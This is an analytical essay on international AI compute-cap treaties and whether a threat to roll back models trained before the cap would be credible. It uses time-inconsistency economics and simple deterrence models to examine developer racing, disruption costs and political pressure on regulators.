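# Would regulators really withdraw AI models trained before a compute cap? Time inconsistency and the credibility of rollback

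## Compute caps, existing models and the threat to withdraw them

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), that anyone may use to train one AI model. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted international agreements around such a cap, hoping to prevent AI systems too powerful for anyone to control. A cap governs future training, but other large models will already exist when it takes effect, and companies that expect the cap have a reason to finish more of them before then. Governments could threaten to withdraw those models later. But many people may depend on them by then, and a company that foresees this may not take the threat seriously.

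### What a cap limits

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, a computer runs it on examples, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers first train the model on a huge general body of data (pre-training) and then, usually at smaller scale, on material that fits it to its intended uses (post-training). Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the weights. The developer pays for training once. After that, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can keep running the model indefinitely.

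A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and a threshold as a way to pick out the models a regulator should look at. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a treaty, acknowledges that limiting capabilities directly would be preferable. It limits compute instead because a developer can estimate the FLOP before training a model, while nobody can confidently predict what the model will be able to do.

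Proposed compute caps differ considerably. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one that would reserve everything above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to halt the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and gives 10²⁵ FLOP as one test for identifying them. Two full treaty texts set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP but treat existing models above it in opposite ways.

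### What two draft treaties do with existing models

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, presents the main provision as a ban on developing AI systems above the threshold, but Article II goes much further. It obliges each state to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of both civilian and military systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. None of the fourteen articles exempts models that predate the treaty or gives their users time to switch. Read literally, the text would make it unlawful to run any model above the threshold, or even to keep a copy, as soon as the treaty took effect for a given state.

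Article IV fits that reading. It requires states to prepare emergency plans, and one of its examples is withdrawing access through an application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model on the developer's servers. But Miotti does not discuss what a general withdrawal would cost or how governments would bring themselves to order one. His summary of Article II mentions only development, so he may not have been thinking much about existing models. He also expects states to lower the threshold over time, as better algorithms get more out of the same computation. Each reduction would put more previously lawful models above the threshold.

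Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a narrower ban that covers only training runs. Article IV of their treaty forbids any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors, and the treaty's technical body may monitor them. The owner of a model that finished training before the agreement may go on using it. No clause grants this right explicitly, but the commentary leaves little doubt. The notes on Article VII list running existing services such as ChatGPT among the legitimate uses of AI chips, and according to the abstract, the agreement would preserve access to "current, safe AI applications".

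The draft does restrict changes to old models. Article II classes any training of an AI that predates the agreement as post-training, whatever its purpose, and Article IV forbids post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. An owner could therefore tune an old model but not put it through another full-scale training run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets up its governing body differently but has the same limits and the same rule for older models.

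The exemption covers many models. By the MIRI team's count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴. The team says it would leave such models in use because developers have openly released the weights of many of them, and no government can stop people from running a file they have already downloaded. That is a good reason for exempting models with open weights, but it does not apply to models whose weights are only on a company's own servers, where an order to stop would have some effect.

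The draft treats those closed models leniently because, as of August 2025, the team thought existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to speed the creation of superintelligence by much. If someone trained a model that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, the team writes, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and by more invasive means. The team therefore insists on stopping before anyone trains such a model. Lenient treatment of old models thus depends on the cap arriving early, and a rush to train larger models before the cap would undermine it.

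The historical precedents in the MIRI draft are at odds with this leniency, because they required states to give up weapons they already had. The draft cites them to show that treaties can set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The draft imposes something similar only on a state that leaves the agreement. That state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and help to certify that it could no longer deploy systems above the thresholds.

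PauseAI's position is somewhere between those of the two texts. It proposes that an international agency approve deployments after testing for dangerous capabilities, but it states no rule for models already in use that exceed its threshold.

### Grandfathering, rollback and racing

A pre-cap model is one that its developer trained above the cap's limit before the cap took effect. Governments have two simple policies for such models: grandfathering, which lets them stay in use, and rollback, which orders their withdrawal from use, whether or not anyone destroys the weights. The MIRI draft grandfathers pre-cap models, while Miotti's text, on its face, rolls them back.

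Grandfathering existing models lets users keep what they have, and it spares governments a fight with them when a new treaty most needs support. But once developers expect a cap, grandfathering also gives each of them a reason to race, meaning to start or speed up a large training run so that it finishes before the cap takes effect.

A cap with grandfathering increases the benefit of having a leading model before the deadline. Without a cap, a leading model loses its place within months because a competitor trains a bigger one. If the cap prevents that, the last models trained before the deadline could lead for years. The MIRI draft would lengthen that lead because it also restricts research into better training methods. Its limit on later post-training gives developers a further reason to put as much as they can into a model before the deadline.

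Developers could do a great deal of training before a cap took effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at a realistic but optimistic rate. The largest data centres have the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s, which at the same rate per chip would reach that total in under three hours. Miotti's treaty would enter into force sixty days after the second state ratified it. In that time, such a data centre could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly five hundred times the limit of 10²⁴. Large runs are less efficient, but even at a tenth of that rate, the resulting model would have used about fifty times the limit.

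Developers would anticipate the end of an agreement, just as those who race to train models before a cap anticipate its start. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when a cap should loosen or lapse, and notes that developers who felt sure of an expiry date could use the time before it to prepare for a burst of development.

If everyone expected a rollback, training a model before the cap would be less profitable. The developer would pay for the whole training run but earn from the model only until it was withdrawn. The developer would also keep some residual value that survives the withdrawal, such as know-how, training data and smaller models derived from the large one. For many projects, these returns would not justify the expense.

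However, the order takes effect after people have built the model into their work. Withdrawing it then imposes a disruption cost, which is what users and the economy lose in the changeover. The race is already over, and withdrawal can't undo it. Removing the models may still reduce any danger they pose, but a regulator who weighs that benefit against the disruption may well decide to leave them alone, and developers can foresee this.

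### The flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave economics its standard account of this kind of problem. One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose society would be best off with no houses there, but once houses are built, it would rather pay for dams and levees than let the houses flood. People would not live on the plain if they knew the government would never build these defences. But they know the government will protect them if enough of them build there, so they build houses and the army's engineers then build the levees.

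A policy is time-inconsistent when it is best to announce it in advance but no longer best to carry it out later. In the levee example, the government does best to announce that it will never build levees, but once the houses exist, refusing to build them is no longer its best choice. This happens even though everyone is rational and the government's aims never change.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if at every date it is the best choice given what people have already done. They find that consistent policies often lead to worse results than a rule the government cannot revisit. This can happen even when policymakers think carefully about the whole future, because people act today on what they expect the government to do later, and nothing makes the later policymaker take that effect into account. It only requires that people have some idea of how the government will respond,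 not that they forecast perfectly.

If Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example is applied to AI, the houses are models trained before the cap, and the levees are the decision to let those models stay. Kydland and Prescott add that the houses are built when no law prohibits them. A compute cap is that kind of law, and racing to train models before it passes is like building houses while the legislature is still debating the ban.

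Two differences make a rollback threat harder to believe than a threat to withhold levees. A government can withhold levees by doing nothing, but to roll back a model it must act over the protests of people who are using it. A flood also strikes those who chose to build, whereas a rollback largely disrupts users who had no say in the training. A third difference makes the threat easier to believe. A house on a flood plain endangers mainly the people inside it, but a pre-cap model might endanger everyone, and a regulator frightened enough of a particular model would withdraw it without having promised to. The threat is least credible for models that are useful and have done no visible harm.

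The article's other short example, patents, comes close to what economists call hold-up, in which one party exploits another's investment or dependence once it can't easily be undone. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. A government that decided each case afresh would therefore refuse the patent, and inventors who foresaw this would have little reason to invent. With AI models, either side could hold up the other. A government could let a company spend heavily on a model and then dictate the conditions for keeping it in use. A company could also defy the government once hospitals and banks relied on its model, expecting that the government would be unwilling to switch it off.

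The usual remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that prevents someone from breaking a promise or threat, penalizes them for breaking it, or makes breaking it less tempting. A law barring public money for levees would be one, though it would be only as strong as the obstacles to repealing it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. A rollback clause in a treaty therefore has little force unless developers believe it will be enforced while they are still deciding whether to start a training run.

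Hardly anyone has written on that exact question. Finke observes that even the ending of such agreements has received little attention, because the first proposals naturally concentrated on the restrictions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a formal model of how a regulator might pace AI development, assumes that the regulator commits to a rule at the outset, so it doesn't address whether the regulator would keep to it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats regulation as a commitment device that helps developers hold one another to their agreements, but it takes the regulator's own commitment as given. Answering the question therefore requires combining the economics of time inconsistency with the record of governments that tried to remove established products, and then judging which lessons apply to the AI proposals.

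## Why a regulator may not carry out a rollback it has threatened

A simple game can separate the models that a rollback threat would deter from those it would not. Suppose one regulator cares only about society as a whole, and one developer stands for all the companies able to train above the cap's limit. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a cap and threatens to withdraw any pre-cap model.
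2. The developer trains such a model or abstains.
3. If the developer trains one, its use spreads and people come to depend on it.
4. The cap takes effect, and the regulator either withdraws the model or lets it stay.

Four quantities, all in the same units, measure society's gains and losses. B is the value of continued use beyond what the best model permitted under the cap would provide. H is the expected harm of continued use, and D is the disruption cost of withdrawal. S is the social cost that racing has already caused by step 4, which might include skipped safety tests, money and chips diverted from better uses, and the spread of know-how for building even larger models.

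If nobody trains a pre-cap model, society gets 0, the baseline. If the developer trains one and the regulator keeps it, society gets B − H − S. If the regulator withdraws it, society gets −S − D.

### Solving the game from the end

Each player chooses based on what they expect to happen next, so solving the game means starting with the last move and working back. At step 4, S appears in both results, so it doesn't affect the regulator's choice. The regulator keeps the model if B − H is greater than −D, that is, unless the model's harm exceeds its benefit by more than the disruption cost.

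Customers who foresee this at step 3 have no reason to hold back from using the model. The developer also foresees it at step 2 and trains the model, provided that training makes money if the model stays in use and loses money otherwise. The announcement at step 1 has no effect because it changes none of the four quantities that matter at step 4.

The regulator would still have liked the threat to work in any case where society does better with no model than with the model and the race together. That is so when B − H is less than S. Combining the two conditions, the threat is time-inconsistent exactly when

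−D < B − H < S.

As an illustration, suppose B = 10, H = 8, S = 5 and D = 2. Keeping the model gives 10 − 8 − 5 = −3, while withdrawing it gives −5 − 2 = −7. So the regulator keeps it, and society ends up with −3 when it could have had 0. The table holds B, S and D fixed and varies the harm, H.

| Expected harm (H) | Result if kept | Result if withdrawn | Regulator's choice | Would commitment have helped? |
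| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | −7 | Keep | No: the model is worth the race |
| 8 | −3 | −7 | Keep | Yes |
| 11 | −6 | −7 | Keep | Yes |
| 13 | −8 | −7 | Withdraw | No: the threat is already credible |

### The middle range

When H is 13, the regulator withdraws the model even without a commitment device, because withdrawing it gives society −7 and leaving it in use gives −8. A developer who knows this won't train the model, so society gets 0. Society therefore does better when the model is more dangerous, because nobody builds it. This requires the developer to know in advance how harmful the regulator will judge the model to be. If the danger is discovered only after people have started using the model, the developer may train it, in which case society gets −7.

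The problem arises when H is between 5 and 12. This range has width S + D, so the problem nearly vanishes if racing does little damage and withdrawal causes little disruption. But S and D account for different parts of the range, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

When H is 11, the model does more harm than good, and the regulator keeps it only because withdrawal would be disruptive. If users could switch to another model without disruption, the regulator would withdraw it. When H is 8, the model does more good than harm once it exists, but the losses from the race that produced it outweigh that benefit. The regulator would keep this model even if D were zero, because keeping it gives −3 and withdrawing it gives −5. To deter developers from training such a model, the regulator must be ready to withdraw it even though, once it exists, it is useful on balance.

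Committing to a rollback is risky. If the developer races anyway, the regulator must take −7 instead of −3. Suppose the developer would certainly race without the commitment and would race with probability p despite it. The commitment then gives −7p on average, which beats −3 only if p is below 3/7, or about 43 percent. A blanket commitment would also deter the model in the table's top row, which is worth having even after subtracting the losses from the race. So the regulator wants a firm threat but also needs a way to specify beforehand which models it covers.

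### Why good intentions are not enough

A regulator in this game need not be weak or corrupt to back down. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), its background paper for their Nobel prize, stresses that time inconsistency does not come from a conflict between the government's aims and its citizens'. Economists treat the present and future policymakers as separate players, even if they are the same person with the same values.

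A regulator that cares more about users can even leave society worse off. Suppose H is 13 again, but the regulator counts the disruption as 4 instead of 2. It now values withdrawal at −9 and keeping the model at −8, so it keeps the model. The developer, who would have abstained if the regulator had counted the disruption as 2, goes ahead, and society gets −8 instead of 0. The Academy describes the same effect in monetary policy. A central bank that cares a great deal about unemployment is tempted to lower it briefly by creating surprise inflation. Workers and firms learn to expect this and set wages accordingly, so the country gets higher inflation and unemployment is no lower.

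Kydland and Prescott proved the point for a general two-period problem. Let W be society's welfare, π₂ the government's policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what private people do in each period. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given and picks the policy for which

∂W/∂π₂ + (∂W/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

This condition counts the policy's direct effect on welfare and its effect through second-period behaviour. A government choosing the best plan in advance has to add another term to the left-hand side:

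(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂W/∂x₁ + (∂W/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The factor in front of the brackets is the change in people's early decisions when they expect a different later policy. The brackets hold the effect of those early decisions on welfare, both directly and through what people do later. The two governments choose the same policy only if one of these factors is zero. In the rollback game, that would mean either that developers would train the same models whatever they expected to happen to them, or that their racing made no difference to society. A rollback is a yes-or-no decision, so the calculus doesn't apply literally, but the regulator at step 4 also ignores how expecting a rollback affects welfare by changing developers' earlier decisions.

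Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, says that time inconsistency arises when people's expectations of future policy affect what they do now and what they do affects others besides themselves. Both conditions hold when developers race to train models before a cap. Stokey also qualifies the claim that everyone in these examples wants the same thing, because the households have symmetric rather than identical interests and do not act as a team. Interests diverge further in AI, where a developer collects the revenue from a model while other people bear much of the risk, so the bad outcome is less paradoxical but no easier to avoid.

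### A developer large enough to change the policy

Kydland and Prescott's home builders on the flood plain are each too small to affect what the government does, but an AI developer may be large enough to do so. *Time Consistency and Investment Incentives in Environmental Policy* (Dijkstra, 2002) begins with a closer precedent, Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. In the 1990s the Dutch government gave the airport an annual noise quota. The airport scheduled so many flights that it had used up the quota by October. To comply, it would have had to close for the rest of the year, and the government tolerated the violation instead.

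Dijkstra's formal model has one polluting firm and a regulator who limits its output. If the regulator sets the limit in advance and sticks to it, the firm invests the amount that is best for society. If the regulator sets the limit after the firm has invested, a regulator who wants the best for society permits more output from a bigger plant, because the additional output is more valuable. The firm anticipates this and overbuilds, partly to get the looser limit. A developer with one very popular AI model could be in the same position, since the harm to its users alone might deter the regulator from withdrawing it.

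Firms can also put pressure on a regulator by not preparing for a rule. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (1999) analyses rules that work only if firms first make irreversible investments that lower the cost of compliance. A firm can refuse to invest to force the regulator to drop the rule. Similarly, a developer that expects a rollback order has little reason to make its model easy to replace, because the regulator is less likely to withdraw a model if doing so would cause serious disruption.

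Dijkstra finds that commitment is not always the better policy when the government uses a tax instead of a direct limit and the firm's investment is all-or-nothing. A rollback is closer to a direct limit, for which commitment gives the best result.

### Reputation and the next government

If a regulator faces the same choice many times, leniency today leads developers to expect leniency later. This gives the regulator a reason to be strict that the game leaves out. Stokey notes that if governments and the public are patient enough, concern for reputation can sustain the good outcome without any binding rule. Countries with stable governments often honour their debts and protect patents even when breaking the promise would bring a quick gain. But she adds that theory explains little about how a government first gets such a reputation.

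A first international compute cap would have no track record. Whether the regulator could build a reputation depends on the treaty. If states set the limit once, the regulator makes one large decision about pre-cap models and has little reason to protect its credibility afterwards. If they keep lowering it, as Miotti expects, each reduction tests the regulator again. In the example, keeping the model is worth 4 more than withdrawing it. A regulator might well accept that loss if it expected strictness now to prevent even two similar races later, each leaving society worse off by 3.

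Governments also change. *Optimal Regulation without Commitment*, by Dovis and Kirpalani, studies a regulator that may either always enforce its rules or reconsider them, when the public can't be sure which. Stokey models a related uncertainty about taxes on investment. A farsighted government keeps taxes low enough for people to go on investing, while a short-sighted one takes what it can whenever it needs money. As short-sighted governments become more likely, a farsighted one has to offer investors better terms to make up for the risk. In her numerical example, a simple legal ceiling on the tax does better than discretion once the chance of a short-sighted government passes 40 percent.

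A strict AI regulator would find it harder to compensate for a lenient successor, because it can't threaten to do more than withdraw every pre-cap model completely. If developers think there is a fair chance that the next government will restore their models, the current government can only add some other penalty.

### Is keeping the model simply the right decision?

One could object that a regulator who changes course at step 4 is being sensible and that there is no failure to explain. By then the race is over, the model is useful, and withdrawing it would hurt people for the sake of an old announcement.

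This is correct as a judgment about step 4. Kydland and Prescott themselves write that it is "hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently", meaning one who always does what is best from that point on. But the developer trained the model because it expected the regulator to reason this way. The best result available at step 4 is −3, and 0 is no longer possible because the developer expected the regulator to settle for −3.

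In the 1970s, some people wanted to tax away oil companies' "excessive" profits and argued, correctly, that this could not change investments already made. But companies that expected such taxes in future would invest less in new oil. Pre-cap models present the opposite problem, because developers that expect the regulator to spare their models will invest too much in them rather than too little.

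The objection holds for models trained before developers had any reason to expect a cap. No threat could have influenced the decision to train them, so withdrawing them deters nothing, except perhaps by showing how the regulator will treat later models. If such a model does more good than harm, the case against withdrawing it is strong. The argument for a binding threat applies to training runs that developers start, enlarge or speed up once they expect a cap.

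Another response is to make the decision before people depend on the model. Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators send some systems to a trial stage and then decide whether to release or withdraw them. A withdrawal at that stage disrupts few people, so D is small. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, propose limiting how much a technology may grow in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. They note that a regulator may "lose incentives to follow through" as a technology grows, and prove that, among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, their adjustable limit is the only one a regulator would never want to abandon. Such a limit could avoid the need for a rollback, but because their model assumes that growth is irreversible, it does not show how to make a rollback credible after developers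 have raced.

### Lobbying and elections

The argument so far assumes that the regulator wants only what is good for society. Real officials also want to keep their jobs, which is a separate reason to doubt the threat. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn what a technology does, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. That power depends on how many voters work in or around the industry, how sympathetic the public finds it, how much money it has and where its supporters live. As the industry becomes more powerful, policymakers become less able to reverse the adoption of AI, even if the evidence for reversing it has become stronger.

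The game can include political pressure by giving the regulator a personal penalty P for ordering a withdrawal, such as lost votes or donations. The regulator now keeps the model whenever B − H is greater than −D − P. Suppose H is 13 and P is 2. Withdrawal is still better for society, at −7 against −8, but the regulator's own payoff from it is −9, so the regulator keeps the model. This failure differs from the one in the original example because a regulator free of political pressure would avoid it. When H is 8, even a perfectly independent and public-spirited regulator would keep the model, since that is the best choice left by the time it decides.

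The 2026 American midterm elections give some idea of the pressure. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z were spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. According to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which gives totals from the analysis in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two leading networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of this, they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores, who lost. He had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature.

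But voters can also push a regulator toward withdrawal. Sledge found the groups changing tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties, and Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans they backed in November lost. If withdrawing a model wins votes, P is negative. In the original example, a political reward worth more than 4 would lead the regulator to withdraw the model without any legal commitment. Counting on that would be risky, because these campaigns were about new rules for AI, while a rollback would take away something many voters were using.

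Political pressure can also affect what a government chooses to commit to. Agur (2021), in *Politically Robust Financial Regulation*, models a government that can force banks to reveal their losses or let them hide them and gamble on recovery. Poorly informed voters punish the government when they learn that a bank has failed, so the government is tempted to let the bank hide its losses. Agur finds that making the government's policy more credible can either strengthen or weaken its willingness to protect the public. With a compute cap, a government worried about angry users could pass a binding law that guarantees grandfathering instead of rollback.

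## How likely and how fast a rollback must be to stop developers racing

In the game above, training a pre-cap model made money if the regulator let the model stay and lost money if the regulator withdrew it. In practice, a developer can't be sure what the regulator will do, and a popular model may earn back its cost before any withdrawal order arrives. A rollback threat can therefore fail to stop developers racing even if the regulator means it and developers mostly believe it.

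### The deterrence formula

Six quantities describe the developer's choice. All but the last are sums of money.

- V is the value to the developer of a model it may keep, after paying for the chips that serve customers.
- C is the cost of training the model.
- A is the value of abstaining.
- E is what the model earns before a withdrawal, again after serving costs.
- R is the residual value left after a withdrawal.
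- q is the chance of a rollback, as the developer sees it.

A developer that races pays C for certain. It then receives V with probability 1 − q, or E + R with probability q. Racing is no better than abstaining when

(1 − q)V + q(E + R) − C ≤ A.

As long as V is greater than E + R, this means that racing stops only if

q ≥ (V − C − A) / (V − E − R).

The top line is what a developer gains from racing if it is certain to keep its model, and the bottom line is what a rollback would take away.

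Suppose V = 30, C = 5 and A = 0. If the regulator withdraws the model on the day of its release, E is 0, and R might be 1. Developers would then race unless they believed the chance of rollback was at least 25/29, or about 86 percent. At 80 percent, they would still race, because they would make an average profit of 1.8.

Suppose the model earns 4 before the regulator acts and leaves a residual value of 3. The formula gives 25/23, which is more than 100 percent, so no probability of rollback is high enough to deter the developer. It spends 5 and gets back 7 even if it is certain to lose the model.

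In general, rollback alone can deter racing only if E + R is at most C + A. If E + R is greater, the regulator has to add something else, such as a fine.

Speed matters because E grows while the model is on sale. Suppose the model earns 1 a month, and V, C and A are the same as before. The table shows the longest time the regulator could leave the model on the market and still deter the developer.

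| Believed chance of rollback (q) | Longest time on sale if R = 1 | Longest time on sale if R = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 4.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 95% | 2.7 months | 0.7 months |
| 90% | 1.2 months | No delay is short enough |
| 85% | No delay is short enough | No delay is short enough |

If developers doubt even slightly that the regulator will act, it has much less time to do so. With R = 1, the regulator has four months if developers are certain it will act, but about five weeks if they think it is 90 percent likely to.

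The delay before a rollback counts from the model's release, which may be long before the cap takes effect. A developer that releases a model a year before the cap has a year to earn money from it, so the prospect of losing it on the cap's first day might not deter the developer from training it. Even a certain and immediate rollback mainly deters training runs that would finish shortly before the cap takes effect.

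### How quickly a model earns back its cost

Companies rarely publish the profit on a single model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates it for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model for four months from August 2025. The estimate uses revenue from all of OpenAI's products because outsiders can't separate one model's share. Over those four months, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on computing for its users, leaving $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch.

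On those figures, if a regulator had withdrawn GPT-5 after four months, OpenAI would have been $3 billion short of recovering the $5 billion, not counting any residual value. At the same monthly profit, recovering the full amount would have taken ten months.

Ten months would give a regulator reasonable time, but $5 billion is probably far too high for C. It includes researchers' pay and experiments that a developer close to launch has already paid for and can't recover by cancelling the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* separates the final run from the rest of research computing, on which OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The final run costs much less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts how the cost of the most expensive run to date has changed over time, using data up to July 2026. That cost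 has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 but is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. At GPT-5's rate of profit, a $500 million run would pay for itself in a month.

C therefore depends on when the developer learns of the threat. A developer that learns early enough can skip both the research and the training run, while one that learns when the run is ready to start can skip only the run. An early announcement makes racing easier to deter in this respect, but it also gives developers more time to race.

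Revenue has grown a great deal since GPT-5. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from Anthropic's share-sale filing that the company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor profile, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure in that quarter at $9.9 billion. That figure covers both training and serving customers, so Anthropic had about $2.4 billion a month left after paying for them. If a new model accounted for a tenth of that, it would repay a $500 million training run in about two months. Anthropic still made an operating loss, but most of its other costs don't depend on whether it trains one more model.

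Sevilla and colleagues estimate OpenAI's profit margin at about 30 percent after computing costs, whereas *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* cites an estimate of more than 70 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model. At a 70 percent margin, GPT-5 would have repaid even the full $5 billion in about five months.

The cost of a training run also depends on long-term chip contracts. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895 billion, according to Rijo, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. A developer that has to pay for its chips whether or not it trains a model gives up only what the chips could have earned in another use. They could earn a lot in the third quarter, when Anthropic was so short of computing power that it bought $5 billion worth at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. But its customers can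 leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand fell and chips stood idle, the cost of racing, C, would drop towards zero.

The largest developers could earn back the cost of a successful model's final training run within a few months of release, and perhaps within weeks. A developer with few customers would need longer, so a slow rollback would threaten newcomers more than the companies most able to race.

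### What a developer keeps

Withdrawing a model on its release day would reduce E to zero but leave much of R intact. One reason is distillation, in which the developer trains a smaller model to imitate the large model's answers to many questions. The smaller model can take far less computation to train, so it might be legal under the cap even though some of its ability comes from a training run that exceeded it. The developer could do this before releasing the large model.

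How much ability passes down in this way is hard to measure, and the available evidence is indirect. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, and that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Distillation probably contributed to both, but so did better data and training methods, and neither figure separates their effects.

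Even if a distilled model kept only a tenth of the large model's value of 30, R would be 3, and a regulator certain to act would have to do so within two months instead of four. An order that also covered derived models would reduce R, provided inspectors could identify them.

Developers also keep what they have learned. Sevilla and colleagues note that the research behind GPT-5 probably helps with later models, and that even an unprofitable model can attract customers and investors. A lasting cap would make some of this less valuable, since experience with very large training runs has little use for a company that may never attempt another. That experience would be worth much more to a developer that expected the cap to lapse.

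### Why a cap raises V

A cap raises V by protecting the leading models from larger successors, which now arrive quickly. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it ranked first among the 136 models Epoch AI tracked. By late 2026 it was tied for 71st out of 242, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three months. They compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", which has to earn its money before something better replaces it.

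A model that earned 1 unit a month would earn 4 units if it stayed at the top for four months, as GPT-5 did, and 30 units if the cap kept stronger models away for two and a half years.

A stricter and longer-lasting cap makes the rollback threat harder to sustain, because developers gain more by getting a model in ahead of it and rollback must be more certain to deter them. With C = 5, A = 0, E = 0 and R = 1, the believed chance of rollback must reach 56 percent when V is 10, 86 percent when V is 30 and 96 percent when V is 100.

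V could rise only so far. Several developers might finish pre-cap models and would then compete on price. Better methods could also bring models trained under the cap closer to the best pre-cap models, as they have brought small open models closer to the frontier. But some of those gains depended on learning from ever-larger models, and the MIRI draft's limits on research would slow the rest.

### When developers race because others do

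So far q, the chance of a rollback, has been fixed, but it may depend on how many developers race. In the regulator's example with H = 13, the model's harm exceeded its benefit by 3, so the regulator withdraws it whenever the disruption cost, D, is less than 3, as it is when D is 2. If D rises to 6 because many developers have raced, withdrawing the models leaves society at −11 and keeping them leaves it at −8, so the regulator keeps them.

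D could well rise that much. A single racing developer's customers can move to rivals whose models comply with the cap. But if every developer races, all their customers need replacement models at once, and nobody has been improving the compliant models or setting aside chips to run them.

The example holds B and H fixed, so it leaves out that more models can also do more harm, which gives the regulator more reason to withdraw them. Other developers' models therefore protect a developer from rollback only if disruption grows faster than net harm as the number of models rises. That seems likely where pre-cap models can easily replace one another but nothing legal under the cap can replace them all.

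Suppose regulators would roll back a lone racer's model but not the models from a general race, and that each developer faces the earlier figures of V = 30, C = 5, A = 0, E = 0 and R = 1. A developer that expects the others to abstain would expect to lose 4 by racing. If it expects them to race, it would expect to gain 25 by racing too. If all the developers share either expectation, they act in a way that makes it come true. A developer that is unsure will race if it puts the chance of a general race above 14 percent, because it then puts the chance of rollback below 86 percent.

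Competition among the racers weakens this effect. If a general race cut V to 12, the developer would need to see a 36 percent chance of such a race before joining. But the developer may also lose customers if it stands aside while others race. If those customers are worth 3, the required chance falls to 29 percent. Some developers may expect to lose far more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that its business will lose to rivals unless it builds AI that can improve itself.

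### House builders, banks and polluters

King (2006) found the same pattern in *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria*, which models Kydland and Prescott's flood plain as a formal game and shows that it has two possible outcomes. To illustrate with figures that fit his assumptions, suppose everyone has an income of 10, living on the plain is worth an extra 1, and a dam would cost each person 2 in tax wherever they live. If nobody lives on the plain, there is no dam and everyone has 10. If everyone else lives there, the government builds the dam, so a person who stays away has 8 and one who joins them has 9. Everyone therefore joins and ends up with 9, less than the 10 they would have if nobody lived there.

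King's bad outcome disappears when there is only one resident, who would pay the whole cost of the dam and so chooses to live elsewhere. This result doesn't carry over to AI, because a lone developer would bear little of the harm and disruption its model caused, and it might have enough customers to protect it without anyone else's help.

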